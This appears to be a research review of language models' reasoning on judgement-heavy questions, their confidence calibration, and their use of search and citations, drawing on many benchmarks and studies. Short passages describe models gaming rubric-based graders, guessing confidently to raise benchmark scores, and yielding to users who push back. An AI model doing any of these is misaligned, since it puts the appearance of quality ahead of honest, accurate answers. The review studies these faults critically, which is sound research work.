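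Researchers would need roughly 1,300 questions in each field to reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two fields when models get about 70% of the questions right. ADRA-Bank's 20 papers per field are far too few for that, even with many statements about each paper.

The hardest part of comparing fields is matching the difficulty of their questions, which requires people. Specialists in each field could answer the same questions as the models, with the same time and resources. Suppose doctors get 60% of the medical questions right and climate scientists get 60% of the climate ones. If a model then scores 80% in medicine and 65% in climate, the difference is at least partly due to the model.

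The same method could test breadth directly. Researchers could ask models and specialists how high a sea wall should be, then add the cost of building it, and then add the question of which neighbourhoods to protect first. Specialists would probably find each version harder than the last. There would be good evidence that breadth is a particular problem for models only if their answers got worse faster than the specialists' did.

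## Why might reasoning be harder when a question is broad or depends on context?

Models struggle when an answer depends on judgement or on details the user has left out, but they do not reliably get worse as a question covers more fields. The most convincing explanation is that developers can train models much more easily on questions with checkable answers. There is also good experimental evidence, though only from small models, that a model can fail a science question because it does not recall the facts it needs. The evidence for the other explanations is weaker.

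### Training favours answers that a program can check

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result against the known answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that worked. This suits a textbook calculation of pollution from a chimney, but no program can grade advice on whether a town should build a sea wall or move inland, so models get far less of this practice on such questions.

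*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) calls a task verification-rich if a system can make a guess, test it quickly and try again, as it can with computer code or a candidate drug. A made-up fact does little damage in these tasks because the next test exposes it. Verification-poor tasks don't allow repeated tests, so experts have to weigh the evidence and reach a consensus. For example, economists cannot rerun a recession under controlled conditions, and the economy may work differently by the time of the next one.

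Most fields contain both questions with definite answers and questions that require expert assessment. In climate science, instruments measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but only experts can assess how close a major ocean current is to collapse. So far, this distinction fits the results better than breadth does. Theoretical physics is a broad field, but the physics problems that the best models solved all had definite answers.

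When 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to assess the stability of that ocean current, Buck and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes had trouble combining figures from different studies, missed caveats, or gave way when a scientist pushed back hard. The trial had no comparison task with answers that were easy to check, so it cannot show that a lack of checking caused these faults.

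TIME reported that GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% on the olympiad-style science questions in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark and 25.3% on its research tasks. The research tasks may be harder for reasons other than breadth or context, though, and GPT-5.2 is now several versions old.

Training models on problems with checkable answers could also help them with other problems. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and both got better at science questions. One model's score rose from 37% to 42%, a larger gain than from training on science. But the science questions also had definite answers, so the benefit may not extend to questions of judgement.

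### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement more directly in *TASTE* by asking whether models can tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. The proposals were about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. No quick test can settle which of two such projects is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other.

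Claude Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tasks.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% could be partly luck. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would probably score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against this.

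Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the scoring guide told them not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

The experts weren't very consistent either. Before discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. They also had only 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals, about six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test therefore shows that models are poor at predicting fairly quick expert judgements, which may themselves be wrong.

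Models have done better on other tests of research judgement. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention broader analyses of AI's "experimental research taste" in which AI's ability to direct its own research exceeded a human expert baseline. This would fit the idea that checkable rewards drive progress, since experiments often give results that a program can check, but these analyses may also differ from TASTE in other ways.

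Researchers disagree about which part of planning research is hardest for models. Hall and Myers found in their own test that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead identifies study design as the weakness. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers in the same four areas later published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

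The choice of standard may explain part of this disagreement, because a good but unusual design would lose marks when compared with what other people did. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because expert reviewers in IdeaTaste gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, even though they did not know which proposals came from AI.

### Training with a rubric

When too few questions have checkable answers, models can be trained on scores that reflect expert judgement. In rubric-based training, a model grades each answer against an expert rubric, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. HealthBench and CLINB already contain rubrics that could be used this way in medicine and climate science.

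Training with a rubric can only be as good as the rubric and the judge. A model may learn to mention every point a rubric is likely to contain without weighing any of them. CLINB's model judge often gave high marks to unsupported statements that matched the expected points, so training with that judge would reward them.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he does not connect it to rubrics, but a weak judge would encourage this kind of fault.

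Citations can also be used to train a model when no program can check its answers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a model on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, with citation data as the measure of a good idea. The model judged research ideas better than GPT-5.2 did, so training can improve judgements of this kind. But papers also get cited for being fashionable, and a doctor's advice to one patient has no equivalent measure.

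### Missing context

Some questions are hard because the answer depends on a fact the user has left out. A farmer who asks which wheat to plant may not mention the soil, and a good adviser would notice and ask. Models get little practice at noticing what is missing from exam questions, which usually include everything needed to answer them.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) examines how models behave when clinical information is missing. The researchers asked five models 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them give a confidence level with each answer. In the first experiment, they added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete". The warnings made little difference. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without a warning and 80% with the strongest one, while its average confidence fell from 91% to 90%.

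The warnings were false alarms, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues had not removed anything from the questions. A model that ignored the warnings and answered correctly had no reason to become less confident, yet they treat it as a failure to recognize uncertainty when a model did not become less confident.

In the second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

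| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Gave a wrong answer with high confidence | Average confidence with the correct option present | Average confidence with it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 42% | 90% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 83% | 91% | 97% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, rarely abstained, but its confidence fell by 12 points, and it made far fewer confident mistakes than the others. The paper's figures for Llama need correcting because they put wrong answers at 80% of the total in one column and confident wrong answers at 83% in another, which is impossible.

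The replacement option was also a poor way to represent missing information. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer was no longer listed, so a doctor would have looked for "none of these". The experiment shows that models are reluctant to reject a bad set of options, but not what they do when a patient forgets to mention a symptom.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers use reasoning models, cites work in which models did significantly worse when they had to decide which medical tests to order than when they received the data at the start. Microsoft's MAI-DxO did well at step-by-step diagnosis, which suggests that software built around a model can make up for some of this weakness.

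Newer models may also be better at noticing missing information. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine details from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but Mowshowitz finds the later GPT-6.2 Astra very bad at working out what a user wants. A test of whether models notice when important facts are deleted from patients' cases would be better evidence than either opinion.

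### Weighing a new piece of evidence

A doctor who has all the facts still has to decide how much each one matters. Medical schools measure this skill with the script concordance test. The candidate reads a short case with a suspected diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and the candidate gets more marks for a rating that more of the panel chose.

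Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever and the doctor suspects pneumonia, but the chest X-ray is clear. Here is how an invented panel of ten might respond.

| Rating | Panel members who chose it | Marks for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

The most popular rating gets full marks. Any other rating gets a fraction of full marks, equal to its votes divided by the votes for the most popular one. A rating of −2, with 3 votes against 6, therefore gets half marks. An ordinary exam would need a single correct rating, even though experienced doctors disagree on the rating.

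The scoring has weaknesses. Members of a panel can all share a bad habit, and a candidate can earn marks without thinking about the case by always avoiding the ends of the scale.

A model that treated every new fact as decisive would choose −2 here and lose half the marks. Ferdinan and colleagues describe a related fault in a study of complicated infections, where reasoning models showed "systematic overconfidence" on tasks that needed flexible judgement. Training may contribute, because practice on problems with one right answer does little to teach a model how much a weak clue should change its answer.

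### Knowing a fact and recalling it

A model can also go wrong by failing to recall the relevant facts before it reasons about them. To study this, Li and colleagues combined questions from ten benchmarks into SciReas, a collection that requires both scientific knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They also made a harder set of 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got right only when it reasoned at length. Reasoning for longer raised GPT-5's score by 3 points on the full collection and by 12 on the harder set.

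The second method, KRUX, separates reasoning from knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, works through a question and then extracts the general facts from its reasoning. A weaker model receives these facts along with the question. If it now answers correctly, it had lacked the facts or failed to recall them. If it still fails, the problem is probably its reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

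| Version of the model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 28% |
| Original, with facts from its own reasoning | 34% | 29% |
| Li and colleagues' best version trained to reason | 42% | 39% |
| Original, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47% | 44% |
| Best version trained to reason, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 54% | 55% |

Supplying the facts helped more than teaching the model to reason, and doing both helped most.

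These results do not show whether the small models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. Li and colleagues investigated this with the versions they had trained only on mathematics. They extracted the facts that the mathematics-trained Qwen model used on questions from MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, and quizzed both that model and the original on them. The original scored 82% and the trained version 81%, so the training had not added this knowledge. Yet when the original model received those facts with the MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy on them rose from 59% to 64%, so it had failed to use facts that it could mostly recall when quizzed.

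The experiment may overstate the importance of recall, because choosing the right facts is part of solving a problem. A list of the facts that DeepSeek-R1 found useful hints at which method to use. Li and colleagues found no leaked answers in the lists they checked from 100 questions, but they accept that key facts make a problem easier by narrowing the search.

The models were also tiny by current standards. In TheoPhysEval, the strongest models solved nearly as many physics problems without web search as with it, so recall may be a smaller obstacle for them. It could still be an obstacle on broad questions. Advice about a sea wall, for example, draws on engineering, climate science and public finance, and a model may have learned the relevant facts from each field but fail to connect them to the question. Li and colleagues did not test such questions.

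### Fields with fewer resources

Models might also do worse in some fields because developers have less specialized material for training and testing them. Ferdinan and colleagues looked for such material by counting the papers that introduced a new model, method, training dataset or benchmark for reasoning in each of the 28 disciplines the European Research Council uses for its evaluation panels. Each category scored 0 for no papers, 1 for one to three, 2 for four to six, and 3 for more than six.

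| Group of disciplines | Methods and training data | Models and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Life sciences | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 1.94 | 1.60 |

The survey found no dedicated reasoning models in three of the disciplines, which cover subjects such as sociology, history and anthropology. The scores fell in every group when Ferdinan and colleagues counted only publicly available resources.

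These scores count resources, not how well models perform. A general-purpose model can learn a lot of history from ordinary books and websites without a special dataset. GPT-5.2's score of 96% on the effects of past policies was in the social sciences, the group with the fewest resources. Poor verification may also partly cause the shortage, because benchmarks are much easier to build for fields in which experts agree on the answers.

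### Errors in a long chain

Advice on a sea wall might rest on ten separate judgements, from the likely rise in sea level to the value of the land behind the wall. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all ten right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Real chains of judgements can be more reliable than this. A model's mistakes may cluster in unfamiliar cases, leaving more of its other answers free of errors. In the extreme case, where all ten judgements are always right or wrong together, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time also gets the whole chain right 95% of the time. Some errors also don't change the conclusion, since the town may need the wall whatever the land is worth.

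A model can also correct itself. Ferdinan and colleagues describe self-repair loops, in which software sends an error message back to the model so it can try again. If this halved the error rate at each step, the chance of getting all ten steps right would rise to about 78%.

If the judgements are harder and the model gets each one right only 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right falls to 35%. An early mistake can also carry through to later steps. A model that starts with too low a figure for sea-level rise will probably set the wall's height too low and underestimate its cost, even if every later step is sound.

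Long chains of reasoning may be one reason models that excel on benchmarks fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Missing context could also explain that result.

Compounding errors are likely to do the most harm on questions whose answers are hard to check. A program with a bug may crash and produce an error message, but a wrong estimate of sea-level rise in 2100 gives no such signal. Some systems make the model review its own draft, but it may miss the same mistake again.

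## Do models know how sure to be?

Language models can predict their own errors to some extent, but their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. They often express more confidence in weakly supported climate claims than the IPCC does, and two of the leading models of late 2026 guess at least half the time when they don't have the answer to a factual question. A 2025 study concluded that longer reasoning makes models overconfident and that search largely solves the problem, but its evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks.

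### Two standards for confidence

A model is calibrated against outcomes if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 of them (60%) right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level, so here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

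The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer has a squared difference of 0.81 if the model was 90% confident and 0.36 if it was 60% confident, so more confident mistakes worsen the score more.

A model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check only if it discriminates, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

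Verification-poor questions have no outcome to check yet, so researchers compare the model with experts instead. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much scientists agree. This scale is separate from terms such as "likely", which give a probability. A claim rated low confidence may still be true. For example, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur because the evidence is inconclusive.

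The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) grades evidence similarly. It places substances and other exposures in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic), 3 (not classifiable) or 4 (probably not carcinogenic). The groups describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous.

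### Guessing the IPCC's confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's latest reports that ended with a confidence label. They removed the labels and asked models to restore them for a test set of 300 sentences. The models could choose low, medium, high or very high. The test left out "very low" because the reports hardly ever use it.

In June 2023, GPT-4 restored 47.0% of the labels after seeing four labelled examples. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists restored 36.2%, barely more than the 33.3% a program would have scored by always answering "medium". The study did not test climate scientists, who might also have found the task hard.

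To measure overconfidence, the researchers scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). The counts of correct labels in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| IPCC's label | Score | GPT-4's average score | Volunteers' average score | Labels GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 5 of 50 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 61 of 100 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 66 of 100 |
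| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 | 9 of 50 |

GPT-4 correctly identified only five of the 50 low-confidence claims, and on average it rated the 50 as medium confidence. Someone who asked it about such a claim would probably have been too confident in it afterward.

But GPT-4 also underrated the best-established claims, and its average over all statements was 1.60, close to the IPCC's 1.50. Its main fault was bunching its answers in the middle of the scale, which overrates weak claims and underrates strong ones. Cohere's Command-XL was more generally overconfident, with an average of 2.18.

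Newer models may also cluster their answers in a narrow range. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and the other models tested described risks with a few moderate words, regardless of the mathematical uncertainty. However, the scoring penalized models for not using the whole range of words, and avoiding extreme language is sometimes sensible.

Models may have produced some of their correct labels in ClimateX from memory. GPT-3.5 separated the four confidence levels about twice as well on the one report published before its training data ended as on the two published afterwards. The reports also cover different subjects, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

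Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models.

| Who or what chose the labels | Correct | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other ClimateX statements | 53.7% | 0.383 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 0.316 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | 0.267 |
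| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 0.253 |
| A program written by o3 | 40.7% | 0.209 |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% | 0.149 |
| Always "medium" (calculated) | 33.3% | 0.111 |

The agreement score is a model's improvement in accuracy over random guessing, divided by the largest possible improvement. Random guessing among four labels is right 25% of the time, so the largest possible improvement is 75 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without search, so its score is (0.487 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.316.

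With 300 statements, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about six points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the older Gemini 1.5 Pro could be due to chance. Progress since then also seems slow. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on ClimateX, and the best, GPT-4.5-preview, which was not a reasoning model, scored 51.3%. There seem to be no published ClimateX results for the leading models of late 2026.

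Much of the score requires no climate science. A short program written by o3 beat the volunteers by looking for telltale words. It labelled sentences containing "very likely" as "high", for example, and those containing "suggest" as "medium". The model wrote the program after repeated requests, having first responded that labelling 300 statements was too long a task.

In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang asked OpenAI's GPT models how confident they were in statements about the impacts of climate change from the IPCC's 2023 summary report. Here too, the models were generally more confident than the IPCC, especially when told to answer as a climate scientist. The ClimateX instructions also cast the model as a "knowledgeable climate science assistant", which may have raised its ratings.

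The ratings measure certainty, not the severity of climate change's impacts, though Tamang describes the result as exaggerating those impacts. A model that has high confidence in a claim the IPCC rates as medium is too sure of the claim, but it has not predicted more severe impacts. Not every model shows this tendency, since the doctoral thesis *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, which reports the same comparison, mentions a baseline model that did not overestimate.

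### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

In one experiment in *Don't Think Twice!*, Lacombe and colleagues varied how much a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could write in its chain of thought, from nothing to 24,576 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Without reasoning, the model labelled 41.7% of the IPCC statements correctly (125 of 300). Its best score, 45.0% (135), came with a reasoning limit of between 64 and 192 tokens, and its worst, 35.7% (107), with a limit of 768. At the maximum limit, it again scored 41.7%.

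The early gain was only ten statements, which could easily be chance. The later fall was larger, but comparing the best and worst of many settings exaggerates the effect. The abstract's claim that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration is too strong, because the model did as well with the longest reasoning as with none.

The results on cancer hazards support the claim better. Lacombe and colleagues asked the model to place 1,053 substances and other exposures in IARC's groups. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% with the maximum amount of reasoning.

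Overconfidence also rose in both tests. On the IPCC statements, it went from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens, and on the cancer hazards, from 15.6% to 35.6% with a limit of 320. The cancer figures are harder to interpret because Group 3 means the evidence doesn't allow a classification, so it isn't really a step on a scale of confidence.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found the opposite with GPT-5. About 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question improved the calibration of both the model's percentages and its wording, compared with no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst at close to that amount.

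The two results are compatible because GPT-5 was judging its own answers, while Gemini was predicting what experts had concluded. Reasoning can expose a mistake in an answer, but it can't supply studies the model doesn't remember. Reasoning models also did better than GPT-4o at choosing IPCC labels when Lu gave them the evidence. These studies do not show that reasoning harms calibration in general.

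### What search adds

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ClimateX from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence, and that better search would help more than longer reasoning.

But the model may have looked up the answers online. Every test statement comes from a freely available IPCC report, which gives the confidence label in brackets after the statement. A search for the statement could therefore return its label, and Lacombe and colleagues describe no step to prevent this.

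In Lu's experiment, the best model had the evidence but not the IPCC's label, and it matched that label only 66% of the time, with three labels to choose from instead of four. Reading the evidence therefore probably accounts for only part of the jump to 89.3%, though the comparison is rough because the models and statements differed.

Looking up the IPCC's own label is a good way to answer a question about an IPCC finding, but it won't help someone who asks about a claim that no panel has assessed. A better test would give models statements from a new report before its publication, along with access to the underlying studies.

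### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has rarely seen. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a model after this stage makes false statements at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

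Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then raise the score but never lower it, as for a student in an exam graded the same way. In one of their tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although they had asked it to answer only if it knew.

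Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question. The questioner picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only above that threshold. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

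| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 − 2.40 = −2.20 |

The threshold should depend on the stakes. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

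By default, models seem to use a much lower threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline a question only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost only about 0.6 points.

The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4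 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another knows 50% and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gets 5% of all the questions wrong and the second 5.5%, so their users would see about the same number of false answers.

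The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable and depends partly on how developers train their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of them at OpenAI, yet 14 months later OpenAI's model had the highest of these four rates.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to stop a model from guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined an average of 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. A higher threshold means a larger penalty, so raising it should have made the models decline more often. But when the threshold rose from 50% to 90% with that line in the prompt, the rate fell by 0.8 points. Explicitly offering the option to abstain had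 a much larger effect than the size of the penalty.

Larger models respond better to penalties for wrong answers, but still not well. Moon reports that in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. A penalty encourages caution, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

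### Confidence in a model's own answers

The training that turns a model into a chatbot seems to damage its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Presenting the questions as a chat added 2.7 points of calibration error. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that such training tends to disrupt calibration.

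Scoring during training may be one cause of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the models that score answers often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models give higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a possible answer, either as the model's earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Depending on how they asked, confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

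This suggests a simple remedy. A user can paste a model's answer into a new message as if they had written it, then ask how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, this reduced overconfidence without retraining. But the researchers tried all four options for every question, so many of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and the leading chatbots may behave differently.

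The wording of an answer is also a weak guide to a model's internal confidence, which researchers estimate from signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak agreement between worded and internal confidence across 30 models and ten tasks. Cues about what attitude to take made the models' answers sound more confident without improving that agreement.

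Reasoning models have the same problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive each step in a chain of thought sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with estimates of internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason hesitated and corrected itself more than the ordinary version, and its decisiveness was 0.46, against 0.80. Yet its estimated internal confidence was slightly higher, at 0.89 against 0.84, so its hesitant wording was not a sign of greater doubt.

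Internal confidence is also hard to measure. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways, and its correlation with the wording ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 depending on the method. Internal confidence can also be wrong, so a model that expresses it faithfully can still mislead people. On a set of very hard expert questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 6% of the time, while all three estimates put its confidence between 0.65 and 0.73.

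### Where confidence is most informative

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found that models' confidence was most informative on broad, practical subjects, which suggests that these subjects are not especially hard for models to judge. He asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100.

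Cacioli measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The average was 0.750 for applied professional subjects (including law, medicine and accounting), 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. The models were least accurate on professional subjects (83%), so easy questions don't explain the high score there. Cacioli suggests, but did not test, that professional questions often depend on a specific fact that the model either recalls or doesn't, whereas plausible steps in formal reasoning can lead to a wrong answer.

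The result is weaker than the number of models makes it seem. It comes from one benchmark, and Cacioli chose the groups of subjects himself. When he compared individual subjects instead of groups, the professional ones did not rank significantly higher than those in science and formal reasoning. Each question has one right answer, unlike a patient's request for advice. The scores measure discrimination, so a model could do well on them and still be far too confident overall.

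Scores for individual models are even less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science, but most models' patterns across subjects changed considerably when Cacioli split the questions into random halves. An earlier version of the study gave OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B an overall score of 0.530, which is close to useless. Cacioli then found that his software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it could not find a stated figure. On the remaining answers, the model scored 0.800.

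Some newer models are less confident in their wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 35% of the questions that its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had confidently got wrong. On those it still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89% to 81%. A hospital or agency that had staff check only answers below 80% confidence would still miss many of these errors.

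## Do models stick to the evidence when they search, cite or come under pressure?

Search usually makes a model's answers more accurate, and models using a well-organized database have matched experts at looking things up. Citations are less dependable. In a 2026 test of long research reports, nearly every link from the leading models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Models have also treated retracted papers as sound and given in to users who disputed the evidence, though most of these tests used small or older models.

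### From question to citation

Search-augmented answering has five steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the answer.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Software turns the user's question into a search. | The question contains a false assumption, or its words differ from those in the sources. |
| Retrieval | The search finds documents that may be relevant. | It misses the right document. |
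| Selection | Software keeps the best few matches, because long inputs are expensive. | It drops the passage with the crucial caveat. |
| Writing | The model writes an answer from the selected text. | The model misreads a figure or adds something from its training. |
| Citation | The model attaches sources to its statements. | The source does not exist, or does not support the statement. |

ChatClimate, a chatbot from 2023, was an early attempt to base climate answers on IPCC reports. Its developers split the reports into short passages, and for each question the software gave GPT-4 the five that matched best. They compared three versions on 13 questions: GPT-4 alone, one that had to use only the IPCC passages, and a hybrid that could use both the passages and GPT-4's own knowledge. The IPCC authors on the team judged the hybrid the most accurate overall, though they were assessing their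 own product.

When asked whether glaciers in Scotland will melt, the hybrid answered that they very likely would, although Scotland has no glaciers. Its answer cited a real IPCC passage about glaciers in general, but the claim about Scotland came from GPT-4's training. The version restricted to IPCC passages answered that it did not have enough information.

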